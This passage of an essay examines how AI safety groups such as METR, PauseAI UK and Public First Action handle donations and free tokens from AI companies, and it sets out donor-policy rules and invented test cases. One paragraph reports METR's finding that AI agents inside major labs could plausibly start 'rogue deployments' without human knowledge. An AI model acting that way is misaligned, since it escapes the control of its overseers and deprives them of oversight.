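PauseAI UK can keep that promise only if it has enough money in the bank. If a donor gives £50,000 in January and starts making demands in October, the group may have already spent most of it on salaries. The American Board had spent half of Rockefeller's gift before it told the public about the donation. The rule also doesn't cover a donor who makes no demands but whom the director would hate to lose.

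Miller would prefer to publish every donation, but he says much of the money on offer depends on keeping donors publicly anonymous. Some donors fear retaliation from their employers, and others don't want AI companies' political groups to target candidates they support. He accepts that secrecy is embarrassing for a campaign that wants pausing AI to seem like common sense. Secrecy also means the group can't name the people who turned it down, because others might then work out who had agreed to donate.

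The public therefore has to trust the board to do checks that the public can't do. The board has good reason to care about the campaign's integrity, but it also wants the campaign to survive, and that could depend on the gifts the board would be judging.

### Public First Action

Public First Action argues for safeguards on AI. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can campaign on political issues without naming its donors. It gives money to three super PACs, of which one is nonpartisan, one supports Democrats and one supports Republicans. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on election advertising but must name their donors. When Public First Action gives to one, the public sees only Public First Action's name.

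Public First Action's only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it is used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concludes that the $5.5 million or more that Public First Action has passed to super PACs must therefore have come from other donors, whom nobody outside the organisation can identify. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

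If Public First Action has raised at least $25.5 million, Anthropic supplied at most about 78% of the total. The share could be far lower, and voters can't find out how much the group relies on one AI company.

Anthropic's condition also restricts less than it seems to, because the donation can free up other donors' money for elections even if none of Anthropic's own money is spent on them. Suppose Public First Action would have spent $2 million from other donors on polling and office rent. It can now pay for those with Anthropic's money and send the $2 million to a super PAC.

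Transformer finds Public First Action's secrecy about its donors ironic, because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future, the rival super PAC backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, names all its donors, though it also funds a non-profit that doesn't have to name its own. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 directly to one of Public First Action's super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer accepts that the arrangement is common in Washington, and that Public First Action exists to reduce the danger from AI, not to reform campaign finance.

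Knowing how common the arrangement is doesn't help a legislator decide whether to trust the group's advice. Anthropic's gift is easier to deal with than a secret donor's because it is public, so anyone can check whether the group's proposals suit Anthropic. Several of the known individual donors, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public.

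### The rules side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the rules and reports described above don't settle the point. The organisation may still have a rule about it.

| | Company money | Executives | Current staff | Former staff | Investors | Free services | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Not stated | Accepts support recommended by Tallinn's fund | Uses free model access and tokens | Names many funders, without amounts |
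| AVERI | Not stated | Not stated | Has accepted from non-executives | Has accepted from non-executives | Has accepted money from Coefficient | Not stated | Named some funders at its launch |
| Epoch AI | Takes contracts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Has accepted from Tallinn and Coefficient | Not stated | Lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and larger contracts without prices |
| Apollo Research | Takes fees, but no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
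| PauseAI UK | Not stated | Not stated | Accepts, with checks | Not stated | Usually accepts, with checks | Not stated | Donors may be anonymous to the public |
| Public First Action | Took $20 million from Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated, though staff have given to its super PACs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Doesn't have to name donors |

Former staff are the biggest gap in these rules. METR's ban, as worded, covers only employees, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who resigned from Anthropic last week, even though she may own as many shares as she did when she worked there. Anthropic's listing will make such donors more common, because staff who have sold their shares won't need to stay for the salary.

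### Barring staff but accepting an investor's money

METR would have to refuse $500 from a junior engineer at Anthropic, yet it lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor who gives through that fund, probably stands to gain far more from the company's success than the engineer does. METR therefore can't justify treating them differently by saying that its donors mustn't profit from Anthropic's success.

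METR could say that it bans donations from AI company employees to keep evaluators apart from the people they evaluate. An engineer at an AI company may work beside the person who arranges METR's access to an unreleased model, or may have built the safeguards that METR is testing. An outside investor usually has no part in this work. This is a good reason to refuse the engineer's money, but the ban removes only one of the ties between METR and company employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

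Another justification for treating the engineer differently from Tallinn is Anthropic's matching scheme. If her gift also brings in company shares, accepting it would break METR's rule against company money, whereas Anthropic doesn't match Tallinn's grants. But this doesn't explain why METR also refuses unmatched cash that an engineer has saved from her salary.

METR might also point out that the fund's evaluators recommend the grants, which puts some distance between Tallinn and METR. METR's wording seems to allow the same arrangement for employees. An Anthropic engineer who gave to one of Longview's pooled funds without naming a recipient would not have directed her money to METR, even if Longview passed some of it on. On this reading, the test is whether the person with the conflict of interest picked METR, and the two policies are consistent provided that Tallinn leaves the choice to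 the evaluators, though he can still decide how much to give through the fund next year.

PauseAI UK is stricter than METR about intermediaries. It treats a major adviser's recommendation much like a donation from the adviser, because some advisers can nearly always find someone to fund what they recommend. If METR did the same, it would look into the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well as the grant's funder, though it could still accept the grant.

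Finally, convenience doesn't excuse METR from asking someone who gives $1 million what they own. Checking where a donor works is easier than checking what they own, and after Anthropic's listing anyone with a pension might hold a few of its shares. But PauseAI UK ignores index funds and questions only its larger donors, and METR could do the same.

The most convincing of these reasons is that METR should be separate from the people it evaluates. This supports a ban on gifts from staff but still allows METR to accept money from an investor. If it does, it shouldn't imply that all its donors are financially independent of Anthropic.

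In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient, and that this explains METR's oddly favourable reviews. Protos reported the claim without verifying it, and noted that Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Alexander Berger of Coefficient replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments together, so it doesn't show whether Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, but the list is incomplete, as it ends with "many others".

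The charge of favourable reviews is also weak, because METR has published findings that a company would be unlikely to pay for. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make these deployments very hard to stop.

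### Free tokens and cash

METR refuses the companies' money but makes significant use of their free tokens, the units by which companies charge for using their models. It has long relied on such help. METR said in an early statement about its role that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it private access and compute credits, and that it didn't yet have formal arrangements with them for evaluating models.

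METR can defend accepting tokens from a company when it uses them to test that company's models. Letting an evaluator run the model under test isn't a favour, just as letting an inspector into a factory isn't a bribe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar view. Kahn reports that it expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access.

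But METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering. Suppose a company supplies $3 million worth, and METR would otherwise have bought $1 million worth to write its own software. The free tokens save METR $1 million that it can spend on salaries. METR is then accepting the equivalent of $1 million in cash from the company while refusing a few hundred dollars from one of the company's engineers. It could remove the inconsistency by paying for the tokens it uses for research and engineering and keeping free access for evaluations. Publishing the value of the tokens would at least let outsiders judge how much they matter.

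Access to the models creates a more serious dependence. METR could replace a lost donor in time, but if Anthropic stopped cooperating, no other company could let METR test the next Claude before its release. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations, and carried out 19 of them in partnership with companies. The other three examined models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

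For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies showed METR their most capable internal models and much private information. METR says that its need for strong working relationships with them affected how it designed the process and some of its judgment calls. Any company could withdraw before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have told the public about the withdrawal. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

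Self-censorship to please funders is hard to prove, but METR has admitted to some restraint, which it exercised to keep its access to companies, not to please donors. The damage seems modest, since METR stands by its conclusions and the companies had no right to approve the public report. Stricter terms might also have led one or more companies to decline to take part. Still, an evaluator that sometimes drops a criticism it is unsure of to keep a company's goodwill will find it harder to persuade sceptics that it would publish a damning one.

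Companies may soon give METR more access on similar terms. That September Dario Amodei proposed that frontier AI companies let outside evaluators "such as METR" work inside them with access like an employee's, and said Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did. Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. Paying full price for every token would not change that, since Anthropic could refuse to sell, and neither would having independent donors. METR would be safer if the law required companies to admit evaluators and the companies couldn't choose which ones.

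## How to write a donor-acceptance policy

A donor-acceptance policy is an organisation's written rule on whose money it takes, on what terms, and who decides. An organisation should write one before a large offer arrives, because its director will find it hard to draft a rule that would mean refusing money already on offer. The policy must also comply with the law, which limits a charity's freedom to refuse donations.

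### What the law allows

Trustees in England and Wales should accept a donation "unless there is very good reason not to", as Orlando Fraser, then chair of the Charity Commission, put it in the regulator's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024). Trustees considering refusal must weigh the risks of refusing, such as cutting services, against the risks of accepting, such as losing supporters. They must also consider the charity's purposes and whether they could make the gift acceptable, for example by renegotiating a condition. The Commission warns them not to let personal views lead them to act against the charity's interests.

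According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *Returning and refusing donations guidance published this morning* (2024), a charity must refuse money from an illegal source, from a donor who lacks mental capacity, or from someone who doesn't own it. Trustees may also refuse a gift whose conditions are severe enough to compromise the charity's independence. Civil Society's *Key considerations when deciding whether to accept or refuse a donation* goes a little further, advising that trustees will probably need to refuse any gift that would undermine independence, unless they and the donor can fix the problem.

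The Commission doesn't think there is one right answer in the remaining cases. The trustees' decision must be "rational and reasonable", within their powers and in the charity's best interests, and they should record their reasons in the minutes.

A trustee who turns down an engineer's gift only because she detests the AI industry would therefore find her decision hard to defend. She could defend it more easily if she could show that accepting the gift would make officials stop trusting the charity's reports or make regular donors leave. This test resembles the marginal-good argument but is narrower, because trustees serve their own charity's interests and can't refuse a gift simply because a malaria charity would do more good with it.

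An American board can generally decline a gift it hasn't accepted, but the rules on giving money back vary by state. GrantStation's *Nonprofits and the Quest for Clean Money* warns that some states might treat donated money as effectively belonging to the public, and regulators could then block its return. New York requires non-profits to have a conflict-of-interest policy.

Returning a gift can be difficult in Britain too. GrantStation reports that several charities that promised to return the Presidents Club's money found that their own governing rules didn't let them. An organisation that wants to be able to return a gift should say so in its agreement with the donor. PauseAI UK's promise to repay anyone who tries to influence its strategy would be easier to keep if each large donor had agreed to it in writing.

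### When creditors can reclaim a gift

A charity may also have to return money it wants to keep. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the managers of its bankruptcy tried to recover donations to repay its customers and creditors. American bankruptcy law lets them reclaim certain payments that an insolvent company made without getting fair value in return, which can include donations, even if the recipient acted honestly. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist organisations, announced in December 2023 that it had paid back about $27 million, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

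An Anthropic engineer owns her vested shares, and no customer of Anthropic can demand them back, even if the share price crashes. Authors who say the company copied their books have a claim against the company, not against a charity she supported.

Creditors might recover a gift if the donor was insolvent when she made it, so PauseAI UK has good reason to ask large donors whether they will remain solvent. Creditors might also recover a gift that an AI company made when it was close to failure.

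### Rules for AI auditors

New state laws may give evaluators a legal reason to refuse some money. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and it may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

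The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, doesn't define "financial interest", and its section on audits doesn't mention gifts, so it is unclear whether the term covers donations. An evaluator that holds donated Anthropic shares has a financial interest in Anthropic on any ordinary reading, so it could not audit the company. An evaluator that accepted $20,000 in cash from an Anthropic engineer probably could, since the engineer isn't the developer and the evaluator owns no part of Anthropic. A grant from Anthropic itself is harder to classify, because someone would have to decide whether hoping for another grant counts as a financial interest.

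California's AB 1405, which became law that September, has broader wording. From 2029 it will bar an auditor from a covered audit if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), specifically barred auditors from having a financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee, having worked for the company in the 12 months before the audit, or taking a job there in the 12 months after. The summary of the final law doesn't mention donations either, but "other interest or relationship" could easily cover a founder who pays for half of an auditor's staff.

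California also passed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for approving "independent verification organisations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to consider whether applicants keep financial relationships from affecting their judgment. Approved organisations will have to report each year any funding change that bears on their independence, which would presumably include a large new gift from a founder. The state has until January 2028 to write the detailed criteria, and could still address donations directly.

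These laws apply to auditors, so a campaign group or a technical laboratory can ignore them. An evaluator that hopes to carry out official audits should assume the strictest plausible reading, because it can relax its rule later if the regulators turn out to be lenient, but it can't easily undo three years of relying on a founder's money.

### Full Fact's policy as a model

Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims by politicians and other public figures, has much the same problem as an AI evaluator, because it may have to criticise its own donors. Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* is a short document that an AI safety organisation could adapt in an afternoon. Full Fact refuses any gift that:

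- conflicts with its mission, values or charitable objectives
- compromises its political neutrality
- has restrictions that its trustees find unacceptable
- could damage its reputation
- it believes to be connected with crime
- comes from someone without the mental ability to decide to donate

Full Fact accepts no donations from governments, seeks a wide range of funders, and names every funder who gives more than £25,000 a year. It researches donors in proportion to the size of their gifts and records what it finds. The trustees review the policy every two years. Full Fact states that no funder may interfere with its editorial decisions and that "funders are not exempt from fact checking".

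An evaluator could make the same promise about testing its donors' companies, but the promise would be hard to check. Full Fact could honour its promise and still choose to check somebody else's claims that week. An evaluator could avoid this problem by announcing which models it will test and by when. A director who wanted to spare a donor's company would then have to break a public timetable.

The ban on gifts that "could" damage Full Fact's reputation is too broad to copy. Almost any gift from an AI company's founder could do that, and under the Commission's guidance trustees have to weigh the damage against the value of the money. The policy's main text also sets no limit on how much of Full Fact's income may come from one donor. AI safety organisations need such a limit more than most charities do, because many of their likely donors got rich from the same few companies.

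### Bans, caps and conditions

Banning a type of donor, as METR does with company staff, separates an evaluator from the people it evaluates. Such a ban takes little work to enforce and is easy to explain to a journalist. Withers' *The Institute of Fundraising's practical guide for dealing with donations* summarises some older British guidance that also lets a charity refuse gifts below a set value without further investigation, to save effort. An evaluator could refuse a $500 cheque from an AI company on the same basis.

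A ban's wording can miss some donors, such as former staff who kept their shares. An evaluator could extend the ban to them for two years after they leave, and for longer if they still own a large stake. The wording can also miss free services. METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

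A cap limits how much of an organisation's income may come from one company's wealth, whether the donor is the company, a founder, an employee or an investor. Suppose an evaluator sets the cap at 20% and has $10 million of other income. It can accept up to $2.5 million, a fifth of its new total of $12.5 million. If the donor later withdrew in anger, the evaluator would lose no more than a fifth of its income and could keep operating.

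The cap falls when other donors leave. If the evaluator's other income fell to $6 million, it could accept only $1.5 million under the cap, so it would lose another $1 million in the year it could least afford to. The organisation should also decide whether to cap money received or money spent. If a founder offers $10 million and the cap applies to money received, she has to pay in four yearly instalments and can threaten to withhold the later ones. A cap on spending would be safer because the organisation could take the whole sum at once and spend $2.5 million a year.

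A cap on the share of income linked to each AI company is enough for an evaluator that reports on companies separately, but a policy body needs a cap on income from AI wealth as a whole. If it gets 20% of its income from the staff of each of three AI companies, 60% comes from people who could lose money if a law slowed down the whole industry.

A ban on conditions leaves the director free to choose projects, but still hoping for the next gift. An organisation can weaken that hope by agreeing at the start that the donor will not give again for, say, five years. The organisation loses money if the donor would have given every year, so this makes most sense for very large gifts.

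### Who knows and who decides

Public disclosure lets a legislator discount an organisation's advice if she thinks donors have shaped it. To do that, she needs to know the amount of each donation, the donor's employer or main source of wealth, and the organisation's total income. Disclosure doesn't remove the donors' influence or the conflict of interest, though.

Disclosure can also become praise, as when a page listing donors is headed "Our generous supporters". A plain table of names and sums does little to honour a donor. According to Withers' *Major gifts and new Charity Commission guidance*, charities have become more cautious about naming buildings after donors since the Sackler scandal, and many want time limits or the right to remove a name. AI safety organisations can avoid this problem by not selling naming rights.

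Recusal means keeping a person with a conflict of interest out of the decisions it affects. It works well when the conflict is an individual's own. For example, a researcher whose brother works at OpenAI can leave the evaluation of OpenAI to her colleagues. It doesn't work when a donation pays everyone's salary, because nobody without the conflict is left to take over. A director could try to hide the donors' names from her researchers, but she would also have to hide them from the public, since researchers can read whatever the organisation publishes.

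Board approval takes the decision away from the director, who has to meet the payroll and may have spent months courting the donor. But board members also want the organisation to survive, and they may know the same people. To limit these pressures, at least one member with no ties to AI companies should have a veto over large gifts, and the board should decide whether a donor is acceptable before it learns the size of the offer. It can check the amount against the cap afterwards. The board should also record the donations it refuses. In 2024 British fundraising rules required charities to record each refusal and the reasons for it, according to the Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of charitable institutions and those who govern them*.

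### Endowments and donated shares

An endowment is a sum that a charity invests so that it can live on the returns. If the gift is irrevocable, it protects the charity from pressure by the donor, because the charity doesn't depend on her next gift. But endowments are expensive. At a 4% spending rate, $10 million pays for $400,000 of work a year, and an evaluator with a $5 million budget would need $125 million to stop fundraising. Locking up money permanently also makes little sense if the next few years matter most for AI safety. Spending the $10 million over five years would give much of the same protection and pay for five times as much work each year.

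An endowment also recreates the conflict if the charity leaves it in AI shares. Selling donated shares as soon as they arrive solves that problem, protects the charity from a crash, and removes the clearest kind of financial interest under the Illinois law. The charity may miss out if the price rises, and it will be tempted to wait. A rule that requires the charity to sell within a few days of receiving the shares, or as soon as any restrictions on selling end, removes that choice. An evaluator could go further and ask the donor's fund to sell the shares first, so that the evaluator receives only cash. None of this removes the conflict created by a donor who keeps the rest of her shares and might give more next year.

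### Does a pooled fund remove influence?

When donors give to a pooled fund without naming a recipient, an evaluator doesn't have to please them directly, but the fund's manager still has to.

Suppose a fund raises $100 million a year, including $60 million from one Anthropic founder. An evaluator that the fund supports publishes a damning report on Claude, and the founder mentions to the fund's manager that she found it unfair. The manager turns down the evaluator's next application and gives a respectable reason. That reason hides the founder's influence without reducing it, and the evaluator can't warn anyone because it doesn't know what happened. If the $100 million came instead from 200 donors giving $500,000 each, losing an angry donor would cut the fund's income by only 0.5%.

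A pooled fund removes a donor's influence only if the fund could do without her money. An organisation should ask how much the largest donor gives, whether donors can direct their money or see grants before the fund makes them, and whether the fund publishes where its money came from. It should also count the AI wealth in each grant towards its own cap. If 60% of the fund's money comes from Anthropic's founders and staff, $1.2 million of a $2 million grant counts towards the cap. If the fund won't disclose its sources, the organisation should count the whole grant.

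A fund's manager has a great deal of power even when the fund has 200 small donors. Some people in effective altruism worry that new donors will send nearly all their donations through a handful of funds whose managers share similar views, so that work those managers don't like gets no money.

### Is a matching gift company money?

With Anthropic's three-to-one match, the employee chooses the charity but three-quarters of the gift comes from the company.

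An organisation that bans company money should treat Anthropic's match as company money, because the shares come from the company, whoever picks the recipient. An organisation that cares only about influence should ask to see the terms of the match before relying on the money. Anthropic could use the match to punish a critic if it can exclude charities or change the terms for future gifts, but not if it must match every eligible gift.

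Accepting the employee's shares but refusing the match would satisfy a strict rule, and she could send the matched shares to another charity. But if both are already in the same donor-advised fund, separating them is mainly a formality.

### Asking newly rich staff for money

An adviser who recommends funds to Anthropic staff has warned that hundreds of charities could each see good reason to approach the staff directly. Together, these approaches would waste a lot of the charities' time and make life miserable for engineers who already work long hours. In his experience, most of the staff would rather choose a fund they trust than judge individual charities. Critics pointed out that this advice suits his employer, since his job is to promote such funds. He agreed, but said he also believed it. Donors who want to choose charities themselves should still be able to, and a charity can make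 that easy by publishing its plans and costs.

The same adviser said fundraisers have some common bad habits, such as asking to meet for advice when they want a grant, or describing a project's purpose to suit the donor's values. A charity can avoid both by saying in the invitation that the meeting is about money, and by giving every donor the same written description of its work. Its staff should also not ask for donations at parties, so that newly rich engineers don't have to wonder which of their friends will send them a proposal.

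AI safety organisations need a few rules that other charities don't. Before an AI company employee donates, the fundraiser should tell her clearly that the organisation may criticise her company. If her pledge or gift of shares is irrevocable, the fundraiser should suggest that she get independent financial advice. An evaluator should never ask a company's staff for money while it is testing that company's models, and the people who negotiate access to models should have no part in fundraising. Gladden's 1905 proposal to stop soliciting gifts but still accept unsolicited ones would suit an organisation that is comfortable with occasional donations from AI company staff but doesn't want to seek them.

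### Four invented offers

**A safety researcher offers $20,000 to a campaign group.** She works at a frontier AI company, and the group wants such companies to stop building frontier AI. Dependence is hardly a concern, because her donation would be about 2% of the group's $1 million annual income. She is also among the least blameworthy people at the company, if she is to blame at all. The difficulty is that the group tells the public that nobody should be earning money this way.

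An AI safety group can defend a rule that it accepts up to $50,000 a year from any AI company employee, publishes the combined total from such donors, and never tells them that a gift makes up for their work. It can keep a donor's name private if she fears for her job, as long as the board knows it. If the group has promised its members that it takes no AI money, it should refuse these donations. It could consult its members about changing the promise, but not while a donation is pending.

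**A co-founder offers $10 million to a model evaluator.** The evaluator has an annual budget of $10 million and tests models from the co-founder's company. The main objection is that the evaluator would come to depend on the donor, and recusal and disclosure wouldn't do enough to prevent this. The gift would pay for half of the evaluator's work that year, so nobody there could recuse themselves from the conflict. Disclosing the gift would be honest, but it would also give sceptics a reason to disbelieve the next favourable report.

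If the money would do 60% as much good elsewhere, the earlier formula limits acceptable damage to 20% of the value of the evaluator's work. Losing the right to audit one of the largest AI companies could easily do more damage than that. The evaluator should refuse the donation, under a rule that it takes nothing from founders, executives or staff of any company it evaluates. It could suggest that the donor give to a pooled fund large enough to keep operating without her money.

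If the evaluator accepted the donation and tested only the donor's competitors, the conflict of interest would be just as bad, since she would profit from reports that their models were dangerous.

A former employee of an AI company offers $500,000 of the company's shares to a technical laboratory. She pledged them while she worked at the company, which will add $1.5 million of shares as a match. She would have little influence over the laboratory, which has $6 million of other income, and outsiders can check its work because it publishes methods that anyone can test. The main concerns are that the laboratory would own $2 million of an AI company's stock and that most of the gift would come from the company itself.

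If the laboratory spent all the money in one year, wealth from that company would pay for 25% of the laboratory's work. If it spread the money over two years, the share would be about 14% a year. The laboratory could defend a policy of accepting matched gifts, selling the shares at once, listing the employee's and the company's parts separately, and counting both towards a cap of 20% of its spending. A laboratory that refuses all company money would have to turn down the match, and should tell the employee so before she makes the transfer.

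**An investor gives through a pooled fund to a policy institute.** The institute advises legislators on AI and has an income of $8 million, including a $2 million grant from the fund. The investor, an early backer of a frontier AI company, supplied 40% of the fund's money. Although the institute never dealt with him, he could lose millions if a proposed liability law passed, and a legislator reading the institute's advice on that law would see only the fund's name.

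His share of the grant is $800,000, or 10% of the institute's income. If the institute also gets $2 million from staff at several AI companies, 35% of its income comes from AI wealth, even though no single company may account for much of that. The institute should accept the grant only if the fund names its large donors and the investor had no say in who received the money. It should then publish the 35% figure beside its recommendations on AI law, and cap its total income from AI wealth at a level it would be willing to defend at a legislative hearing.
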